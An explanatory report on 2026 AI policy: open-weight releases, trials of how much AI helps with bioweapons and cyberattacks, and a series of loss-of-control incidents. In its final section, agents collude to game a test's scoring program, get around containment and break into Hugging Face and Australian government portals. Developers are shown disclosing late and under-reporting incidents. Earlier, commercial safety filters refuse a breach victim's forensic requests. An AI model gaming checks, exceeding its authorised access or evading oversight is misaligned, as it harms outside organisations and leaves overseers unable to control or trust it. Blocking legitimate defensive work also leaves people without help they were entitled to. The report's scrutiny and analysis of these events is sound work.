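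The letter appeared on 24 July. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists its 25 initial signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and the French AI developer Mistral. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX, but Anthropic did not sign.

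The signatories argued that open weights lower costs, strengthen competition and let customers control their own data. On safety, they argued that a few closed models create "single points of failure" and can go wrong in ways outsiders can't detect. They admitted that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but thought a ban was the wrong response. They asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, fund shared data and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions.

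Amodei replied that Anthropic had never sought a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", as Quartz (2026) reported. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all capable models, open or closed. He also wanted limits on chip exports to China and action against Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones, which is called distillation. He disagreed most with the letter's claim about defence. He thought broad access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, and wanted tests before release to settle the question.

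That reply is more moderate than a ban. The letter's evidence for its safety claim was thin because the signatories relied on the history of open-source software, which has little bearing on pathogens.

Almost everyone involved also had money at stake. Forlini (2026) points out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that Nvidia sells the chips people need to run open models, and OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia. Replit, which builds coding tools on other companies' models, welcomed the pressure on prices. OpenAI sells closed models, but it may fear the government deciding which models companies can offer. In June the administration had effectively forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. Anthropic also sells closed models, so cheap open ones threaten its income.

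### How Hugging Face used an open model

Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on its systems eight days before the letter appeared. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company investigated the attack.

The attackers uploaded a malicious dataset, used it to run their own code on one of Hugging Face's machines, and then moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The company's monitoring software, which uses a language model to pick out suspicious activity, flagged the attack. To reconstruct it, staff needed AI agents to go through a log of more than 17,000 events.

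Hugging Face first tried leading closed models through the providers' commercial services, but the work required submitting real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own hardware. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attackers' data nor the stolen passwords and keys left Hugging Face's systems. In *How OpenAI Hacked Hugging Face*, the security company PromptArmor quotes a later technical write-up, according to which Claude Opus and Fable treated "reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one". This is the problem of missing context that Kapoor and Narayanan described, except that here it stopped a defender.

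Hugging Face did not yet know who had attacked it. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible, so keeping their weights private had not kept them under control. Sherman (2026) observed in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that an American closed model had carried out the attack and a Chinese open one had helped with the defence.

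The incident is good evidence that defenders should have a capable model ready on their own computers, but weaker evidence that everybody should be able to download one. The open model helped staff understand the break-in but did not prevent it. Hugging Face also had access to closed models, but their filters blocked its requests, so a provider could have solved much of the problem by lifting the filters for a verified victim. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models. Its business also depends on open models, though it is unlikely to have invented the blocked requests.

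Anthropic already offers something like verified access through Project Glasswing, which lets approved organisations use its cyber models to find and fix flaws. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* objects that the approved lists for the most capable American models cover only a few hundred organisations, and that the people compiling them can't predict who will be attacked next. A small hospital would probably not be on the list, and it couldn't wait a week for approval while intruders moved through its network. It might also lack the hardware or staff to run a large open model, so it would need outside help with either option.

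### Is safety a cover for protecting incumbents?

Regulatory capture occurs when a rule or regulator comes to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. The economist George Stigler, who made the idea famous in 1971, gave the example of state weight limits for lorries, which helped the railways by holding back a competitor. Critics think closed AI companies want something similar. In July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning Washington about open models, and that David Sacks was among those who saw a risk of capture. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel".

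Anthropic and OpenAI do have this motive. The bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from their coding tools to Chinese open-weight models and cut its coding costs by 90%, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* Both AI companies have been preparing to sell shares to the public, so losing such customers is especially awkward.

A motive doesn't prove capture, though, and the companies' actual requests are a better test.

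- Limits on chip exports would mainly burden Chinese developers, who release many of the leading open models. OpenAI reportedly supports such limits, and Anthropic has asked for them openly. Both would gain commercially.
- Action against distillation would also fall mostly on competitors, because it would stop them from catching up cheaply by learning from the leaders' models.
- Mandatory testing would bind OpenAI and Anthropic too. Anthropic's proposed thresholds for revenue and research spending would exempt most small developers, and OpenAI told Congress in September that its proposed rules should not restrict open models.

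The first two requests fit the capture theory well, but the third fits it badly. Still, a testing rule that looks neutral can burden open developers more than closed ones. Suppose a model can provide dangerous information and its developer has trained it to refuse. A closed version might pass because the company can keep the refusals in place, but an open version should fail because users can remove them. Kapoor and colleagues add that open developers can hardly comply with a duty to control what users do later, since they can't see those users. This extra burden is unfair only if open models don't pose extra danger, so the capture argument depends on the evidence about risk.

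OpenAI's behaviour also complicates the theory. It signed the open-weights letter within days of the Axios report, and a company determined to outlaw its open competitors would have been very unlikely to sign it. But OpenAI may have signed for appearances, or to discourage government interference with its own products.

A company's warning can be right even when the company stands to gain from it. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, endorsed international limits on them. It expected to sell the substitutes, but the damage was real. A company's warning can be checked by asking people with nothing to sell. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics at the University of Staffordshire, told Tom's Hardware that she worries about open models altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. She doubted that their value to security researchers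 outweighed the harm. Nvidia's enthusiasm for open models should be treated with the same scepticism, since it doesn't show that they are safe.

### Weights that nobody can recall

The hardest objection to open release is that it is permanent. If someone discovers a dangerous ability after release, nobody can withdraw the model. Meta found this out when it offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers and the weights leaked soon afterwards, in March 2023.

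Supporters rightly reply that private weights can also be stolen or leaked, and that other developers will soon match them anyway. The two choices still aren't equal, because a thief usually has reasons not to share a stolen model with everyone, and even a few months' delay can give software makers time to repair flaws. Publication also can't be undone, whereas a company that keeps a model closed can still release it later.

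A developer can decide whether to delay a release by estimating its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that from models already available. Suppose the developer estimates a 2% chance that its model would help someone do $10 billion of damage, an expected loss of $200 million. If six months of tests would reveal the danger but delay $50 million of benefits to users, waiting is clearly worthwhile. If people can already download an equally capable model, waiting prevents almost no damage, and the developer may as well publish.

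OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 gradually in 2019, publishing four versions of increasing size between February and November. It watched for misuse before releasing each larger one and found no evidence of any. GPT-2 was weak by current standards, but the same procedure would suit a stronger model if the smaller versions gave some warning of what the largest could do.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of the objection. They write that open release would help society cope with ordinary misuse but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to support open release cautiously and be ready to change course.

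## How much AI helps people build weapons and mount cyberattacks

Whether governments should license AI models or let developers publish them depends partly on how much more an attacker can do with a model than without one. The direct way to measure this is to give a model to some people, withhold it from others and compare the results. Researchers have done this in a biology laboratory, but only once with more than about ten people. The evidence on cyberattacks comes mostly from tests of models attacking practice networks and from cases where criminals and spies used models against real networks.

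### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a trial with 153 novices, most of them undergraduates. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind a chatbot.) None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to a group that could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models of summer 2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

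Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with goals but no instructions. The tasks stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group had produced them. Before the trial, the researchers chose as their main measure the number of people who completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

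Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person is almost no evidence of which group was better, and two more successes would have put the AI group ahead, at 7.8%. Active Site, which ran the trial, acknowledged this weakness in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 of 100 novices would succeed at a task without AI, the estimate implies that about 28 would succeed with it, with an interval from 15 to 52. AI could therefore slightly reduce novices' success, have no effect or increase it a lot. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data,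 so it deserves less weight than the main result.

The trial was too small to reliably detect a moderate effect. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. At the much lower rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but poor evidence that they made no difference.

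Some of the smaller results suggest that AI helped. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. More people in the AI group also reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. The difference in cell-growing success rates narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, and the researchers made several such comparisons, so chance may explain part of it.

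Conditions in the laboratory differed from an attacker's in ways that could bias the result in either direction. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, hide their work or join the separate tasks into one project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. But they could work only during the sessions, for eight weeks, while a determined attacker could take years.

### Why the models didn't help more

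One explanation is tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and can't easily get from text. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample clean. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, better chatbots may not remove it.

The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice, which newer models could correct. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. A novice may not notice the error until an experiment fails days later, and may then blame their own technique.

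In November 2026, researchers at RAND, an American think tank, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tested this second explanation on the trial's records. Their paper, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans), examined the DNA task, in which participants first had to choose components, a step they could do entirely at a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had chosen correctly but only 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed, which made laboratory skill look like the main difficulty.

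But many of the 56 had ordered several components, including wrong ones. The researchers checked the laboratory notebooks and found that only 29 people had used both the right components and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded, so poor advice stopped more people, and laboratory work fewer, than it had seemed. The 41% may overstate how well novices in general would do, because those who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

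Rodriguez and colleagues add that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and handle badly written questions better. A repeat of the trial could therefore show a larger effect. As of early December, nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

### Tests at a desk

AI has helped people much more in tests that need no laboratory than in laboratory tests, at least since the models improved. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes two early studies that found little benefit from AI. OpenAI tested 100 people and found at most a mild, statistically insignificant benefit from GPT-4 compared with the internet alone. RAND asked teams to plan biological attacks and found no significant difference between plans written with and without AI.

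A study from February 2026 found a much larger effect. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, then at the data company Scale AI, and his colleagues gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. This is a concern for companies that rely on those safeguards, although the study did not test a sustained attempt to build a weapon.

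AI models working alone scored higher than novices using AI on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. According to Hindustan Times, leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, novices with AI scored 28%, and recent models alone scored between 55% and 61%. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialities in early 2025. Yet o3 was among the models available in the Hong trial, so a model's high score on a written test doesn't guarantee that a beginner using it will succeed in the lab.

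AI may add more risk by helping trained biologists than by helping novices. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 novices and 10 trained biologists want to start an epidemic. AI raises each novice's chance of success from zero to 0.01%, and each biologist's from 1% to 3%. This adds 0.1 expected successful attacks by novices and 0.2 by biologists. In reality, there are probably very few trained biologists who want to start an epidemic. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that people with a motive for such an attack rarely have the expertise, and that no AI-enabled biological attack had happened by February 2026.

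There is some evidence that AI helps experts with planning. When Anthropic tested its Claude Mythos Preview model, biologists with PhD-level training wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with the model scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. The graders considered none of the plans fully workable. Nobody appears to have run a laboratory trial of how much AI helps experts.

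The review also reports that AI agents beat the median expert in a test of evading DNA suppliers' screening. Supporters of open release who would defend targets instead of restricting models count on such checkpoints to stop an attacker, so the screening will have to improve along with the models.

### From laboratory skill to the risk of an outbreak

Even if AI had a large effect on laboratory work, causing an epidemic would take several more steps. Parry, Williams and colleagues tried to link laboratory effects to epidemics in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by surveying 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions.

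Before the results of the Hong trial came out, the median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. The virologists, who know the work best, gave the least accurate forecasts, 30% and 40%. This is a reason to be careful with expert opinion about how much AI helps, including the opinions companies cite when they rate their models.

The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%, which fell to 0.2% after they learned the trial's results. It would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

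So, in the forecasters' judgement, even a fivefold increase in novices' success would roughly double the danger, from 0.3% to 0.7% a year. For a pandemic that kills 100,000 people, the added risk amounts to 400 expected deaths a year, and a severe pandemic could kill far more. Most forecasters did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the AI group in a 2026 repeat was only 7%. They had overestimated the models of 2025, but Parry and colleagues point out that forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would improve on written tests.

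### Why a precautionary rating is not a measurement

AI companies often sound more worried than the Hong trial justifies. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background make biological weapons. OpenAI, for example, gave its ChatGPT agent a High rating in biology and extended the rating to GPT-5 a month later.

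Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make a known type of weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can help skilled teams make a new type that could do far more damage than past disasters. Anthropic protects its strongest models as though they had reached CB-1. In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (a report on tests and safeguards), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not reached CB-2.

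A company gives a model a precautionary rating when it can't rule out that the model is over a danger threshold. Suppose a company applies its strictest safeguards unless it is 90% sure that a model is below the threshold. A model with a 15% chance of being over the threshold then gets the same rating as one with a 95% chance. The rating can also rise because new models answer nearly all of a test's questions correctly. The company can then no longer use the test to show that a model is safe, and it may raise the rating without having measured how much the model helps real people build weapons or mount cyberattacks.

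This is a sensible way to decide on safeguards, because the first proof that a model is dangerous might be an attack. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* (randomised controlled trial), written by a researcher who worked on the Hong trial, advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. But a High or CB-1 rating does not show that beginners can now build biological weapons. A company's statement that a model has not reached CB-2 needs just as much caution, because the company would have to pay for stricter safeguards if it had.

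### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are easier to study than biological weapons because a test can closely resemble a real attack. A model that breaks into a practice computer uses the same kind of commands it would use against a bank. The test requires no manual skill or living cells, and testers can repeat it many times a day.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body, tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built as targets. Taking over one range, which represents a company's network, requires 32 steps, and UK AISI estimated that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

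With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be below 10% or above 60%. But one success is enough to show that a model can take over that network by itself. The four successes in the Hong trial don't show that AI made success possible, because five people succeeded without it.

The ranges are easier to break into than a well-protected company. UK AISI's networks had no staff trying to stop the intruder, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. A high score is therefore stronger evidence of a threat to small, poorly defended organisations than to a large bank. But AI agents can also break into real systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July.

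OpenAI gave its GPT-6 Astra model a higher danger rating for cybersecurity than it has given any model for biology. On 7 August 2026 it said it couldn't rule out that Astra would reach Critical, its highest level, in cybersecurity. On 1 September it named Astra its first model at that level. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The rating is the company's own judgement, but outsiders can test it more directly than a biology rating, because an attack on a practice system either works or fails.

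Attackers have also used AI against real targets. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and to demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. In November 2025 it reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used the same tool against about 30 targets and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for four to six important decisions in each campaign. The model also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work.

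These cases don't show what would have happened without AI. State hackers broke into companies long before chatbots existed, and this group might have reached some of the same targets more slowly without AI. The evidence that models can carry out much of an attack is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much extra damage they cause. Anthropic is the only source for many of the details, though it had little to gain by inventing a case of its own product helping spies.

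The spying campaign might also fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, however much damage it did, because a lawyer could argue that four human decisions amount to meaningful oversight.

### Worst-case tests of open models

Attackers can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing requests. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers therefore tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes their method, called malicious fine-tuning. They gave one version a web browser and trained it on biology tasks related to creating threats, and they trained another on hacking competitions.

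Both versions of gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the High level in biology and cybersecurity. The researchers also compared gpt-oss with other open models to estimate its marginal risk, and concluded that it might slightly increase what open models could do in biology but did not increase it substantially. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), another open model already scored as well or nearly as well on most of the biology tests.

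This is the right kind of test for an open release, and it was strict for its time because few attackers could train a model as skilfully as OpenAI. But the result applies only to models about as capable as gpt-oss. Kimi K3, the open-weight model that prompted the industry letter in July 2026, is far more capable. Published weights also stay available as training methods improve, so an attacker in 2028 might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI could in 2025.

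Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a newer trial in which novices did desk work on biological threats with either the open model Kimi K3 or Beam, the company's first open-weight model. Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The difference was not statistically significant, but with groups this small, only a very large difference would have been.

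The result offers some reassurance that Beam adds little to the danger already posed by Kimi K3. But comparing two AI models can't show how much either one adds to what people can already find on the internet. Reflection AI is running laboratory trials, which should be more informative. It also reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, which matters for ordinary users but not for an attacker who retrains the model.

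### How the evidence bears on the three approaches

The evidence from biology gives advocates of open release their strongest support. Beginners with unfiltered models did no better at the full sequence than beginners with a search engine, and the worst-case tests of gpt-oss found little added risk. These results make it hard to justify a ban on all open-weight models on biological grounds, but they aren't enough to justify publishing every future model, especially since the expert plans and the 2026 desk tests show much larger effects.

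Supporters of binding law can point to cybersecurity. If a model can take over a network by itself, a government can demonstrate that danger before acting, so legislators don't have to rely on a forecast. The evidence also favours independent testing, because UK AISI's results are useful in a way that a company's rating of its own product can't be. It supports a full licensing system less strongly, since the tests don't show how much damage a licence would prevent.

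The record on self-regulation is mixed. Anthropic detected the spying campaign, blocked the accounts and told the public, which it could not have done if the attackers had used a downloaded model. But the attackers had already broken into several targets using a closed model that was supposed to refuse such work. The case for closed models over open ones therefore depends partly on how many attacks their safeguards stop.

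### A trial that could settle the biology question

A better laboratory trial would have to measure the effect of openness as well as the effect of AI. It would need these features:

- **Groups.** One group would use only the internet. The second would also have the strongest open-weight model, retrained not to refuse. The third would have a leading closed model with its normal safeguards, and the fourth the same closed model without them.
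- **Participants.** Half would be novices, and half would have a year or two of laboratory training, with separate results for each half.
- **Outcome.** Judges who didn't know the groups would record success at a complete sequence of tasks with a harmless virus, and how far each person got. The organisers would publish in advance how large an effect they would consider dangerous.
- **Sample.** If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, as in the Hong trial, a 90% chance of detecting a doubling requires roughly 350 novices in each group, or 1,400 in all. More time in the laboratory would make the trial cheaper. If 20% could succeed without AI, about 90 in each group would be enough.

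If the novices with the open model did about as well as those with only the internet, and the confidence interval ruled out a doubling of the success rate, the case against publishing models of that strength because of biological risk would be weak. If the open model raised success fivefold and the protected closed model did not, the case for testing models before anyone publishes the weights would be very strong. If the protected closed model helped as much as the open one, companies could no longer claim that their safeguards make closed models safer.

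Money is probably not the main obstacle to the trial, since GovAI ranks cost below the shortage of skilled people, especially people who can run such a complicated operation. The United Kingdom's new AI Biosecurity Lab could be a good place to run it. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Because the trial could embarrass those two companies, someone independent of them should control its design and publication.

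Trials that measure how much AI helps people are hard to complete and publish quickly. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, after AI companies had released stronger models. GovAI recommends a new trial every six months. Even at that pace, an open-weight model could be on thousands of computers before anyone knew the result.

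## How companies and governments handled the 2026 loss-of-control incidents

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly acted outside their authorised scope. During training and testing, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic entered other organisations' systems. No regulator had to approve those tests, so the incidents show how well developers notice such behaviour, stop it and warn the people affected when the state doesn't require them to.

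### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack on Hugging Face started when agents tried to cheat on a test. OpenAI was testing its models, with some safeguards turned off, on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, no model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

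OpenAI let three outside researchers study what the agents had done, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack was outside their task. The paper also describes one agent that decided not to take part.

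OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack:

- **About 26 May:** An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to ExploitGym, but the people on call advise that the test can continue.
- **5 July:** Staff find that agents have taken control of a shared internal service. They take it offline and tighten the limits on what agents can reach.
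- **7 July:** Cyber tests resume. By the next day agents are back on the internet.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents break into Hugging Face.

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion itself, and had told the police by the time it published its notice on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert, three days later, was about its agents' activity on OpenAI's systems. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face. The two companies soon realised that they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

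OpenAI promptly admitted what had happened once it understood it. It would probably have found out even without Hugging Face's notice, since it discovered the stolen credentials in its own investigation. But by then the attack had been over for a week, and the break-in had started 46 days after unauthorised internet access was first noticed. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

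Stopping the agents was easier than noticing them. Staff began shutting down the test about five and a half hours after the 19 July alert. By 23 July they thought they had shut down everything that used the same family of models, but on 29 July they found one more, rarely used version.

OpenAI now uses AI models to check other models' reasoning for misconduct. It says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but staff did receive an alert on 27 June and let the test run.

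### What the outside investigators could check

Wijk and his colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. They had to leave out the warnings in May, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and how it handled the incident. They also couldn't run the main model involved. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

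According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so in the report. They also admit that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting decisions. This makes the report good evidence of what the agents did, but the public had to rely on OpenAI for an account of how its staff responded to the warnings.

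A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted investigators to have the same access and independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates American plane crashes. The reader thought a law should require this if companies wouldn't agree to it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says a thorough investigation needs to include running the models involved, reading complete records, interviewing staff and searching the training data.

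In November OpenAI agreed to give four outside groups, including METR, access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This should let outsiders see problems before an incident, though OpenAI still decides who gets access.

### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia was the clearest test of whether a company will promptly warn a government. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a Services Australia statistics portal and retrieved some data that weren't public. Services Australia runs Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

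Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath of the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing old agent runs, and its security team had a record of it by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company waited another 29 days before emailing Services Australia, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

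The email arrived at 2:42 am on 10 September, but nobody at the agency noticed it for almost 36 hours. Technical staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email and 92 days after it happened. In messages to each other, government staff also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

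A parliamentary inquiry then called the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear, as AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026) reported. Sam Altman declined and sent Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who appeared in Sydney on 6 October and said, "I want to begin with an apology." The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

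According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone, but had learned that it was better to "inform even with partial information". He agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI hadn't sent the email. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that he also promised immediate notice in future and supported mandatory reporting.

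The Medicare breach was one of several incidents. OpenAI's agents had obtained data, some of it not public, from at least five Australian government websites, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) mentions a notice about a sixth. Worldwide, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day searching its records back to November 2025. At the same hearing, Anthropic said a review of its own records had found no unauthorised activity on Australian government systems.

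A reporting law would have shortened only part of the delay. If Australia had required notice within three days of discovery, Services Australia would have heard 57 days after the breach instead of 83. Only better monitoring, by OpenAI or the agency, could have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI couldn't report a breach it didn't yet know about. The government could have saved most of its own nine days with an official contact point staffed around the clock.

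### Other incidents and how long disclosure took

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case.

On 25 September OpenAI said it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the agents didn't appear to have disclosed any non-public information, but OpenAI was concerned enough to warn the agencies. Transluce, a company that evaluates AI models, said agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack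 into a Department of Education website, though OpenAI had not confirmed this.

Five days earlier, an agent in training had reached an outside chatbot despite OpenAI's new restrictions. The company's monitoring detected this within minutes, but the run didn't stop automatically and continued for two hours before staff stepped in. These details, which no court has tested yet, come from a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November, as described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

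| What happened | Who noticed or first reported it | When the developer knew | When it told others | Delay | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July | 9 days from the start of the attack to notice | Outside investigation, training pause |
| An OpenAI agent entered a Medicare portal, 19 June | OpenAI | By 12 August | Services Australia on 10 September | 83 days, at least 29 of them after OpenAI knew | Apology, parliamentary hearing, government taskforce |
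| Anthropic models breached three organisations in tests going back to April | Anthropic | By 30 July | The public on 30 July | About three months or more from the earliest tests | Halt to external cyber evaluations |
| An OpenAI agent in training contacted an outside chatbot, 20 September | OpenAI's monitoring | Within minutes | The public by 25 September | Up to 5 days | Training pause until 1 October |

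OpenAI noticed problems much faster in September than in June or July, which suggests that its new monitoring works at least some of the time. But the table can include only incidents that somebody made public. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI told his investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests, while it had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time he sued.

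IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the 80 cases are OpenAI's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks. Many of the unpublished ones may have been trivial, and OpenAI may have told the affected organisations privately. Without a list, nobody outside the company can judge whether it made the right choices about which cases to publish. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab" (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

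### The pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI has paused training twice since July. After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped all work with the main model responsible. For two weeks it also suspended some training of models meant for release, and it delayed its largest planned run until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). After the September incident, it paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

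Training resumed on 1 October, eleven days after the incident and six after the announcement. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *OpenAI met sous cloche ses IA les plus avancées* reports that OpenAI now wants to train its strongest models without internet access, using a large stored collection of web pages instead. Anthropic doubts that such a collection can imitate complicated web research well enough. If Anthropic is right, OpenAI's models may become worse at this research, and the company may lose customers to a competitor that kept its agents online.

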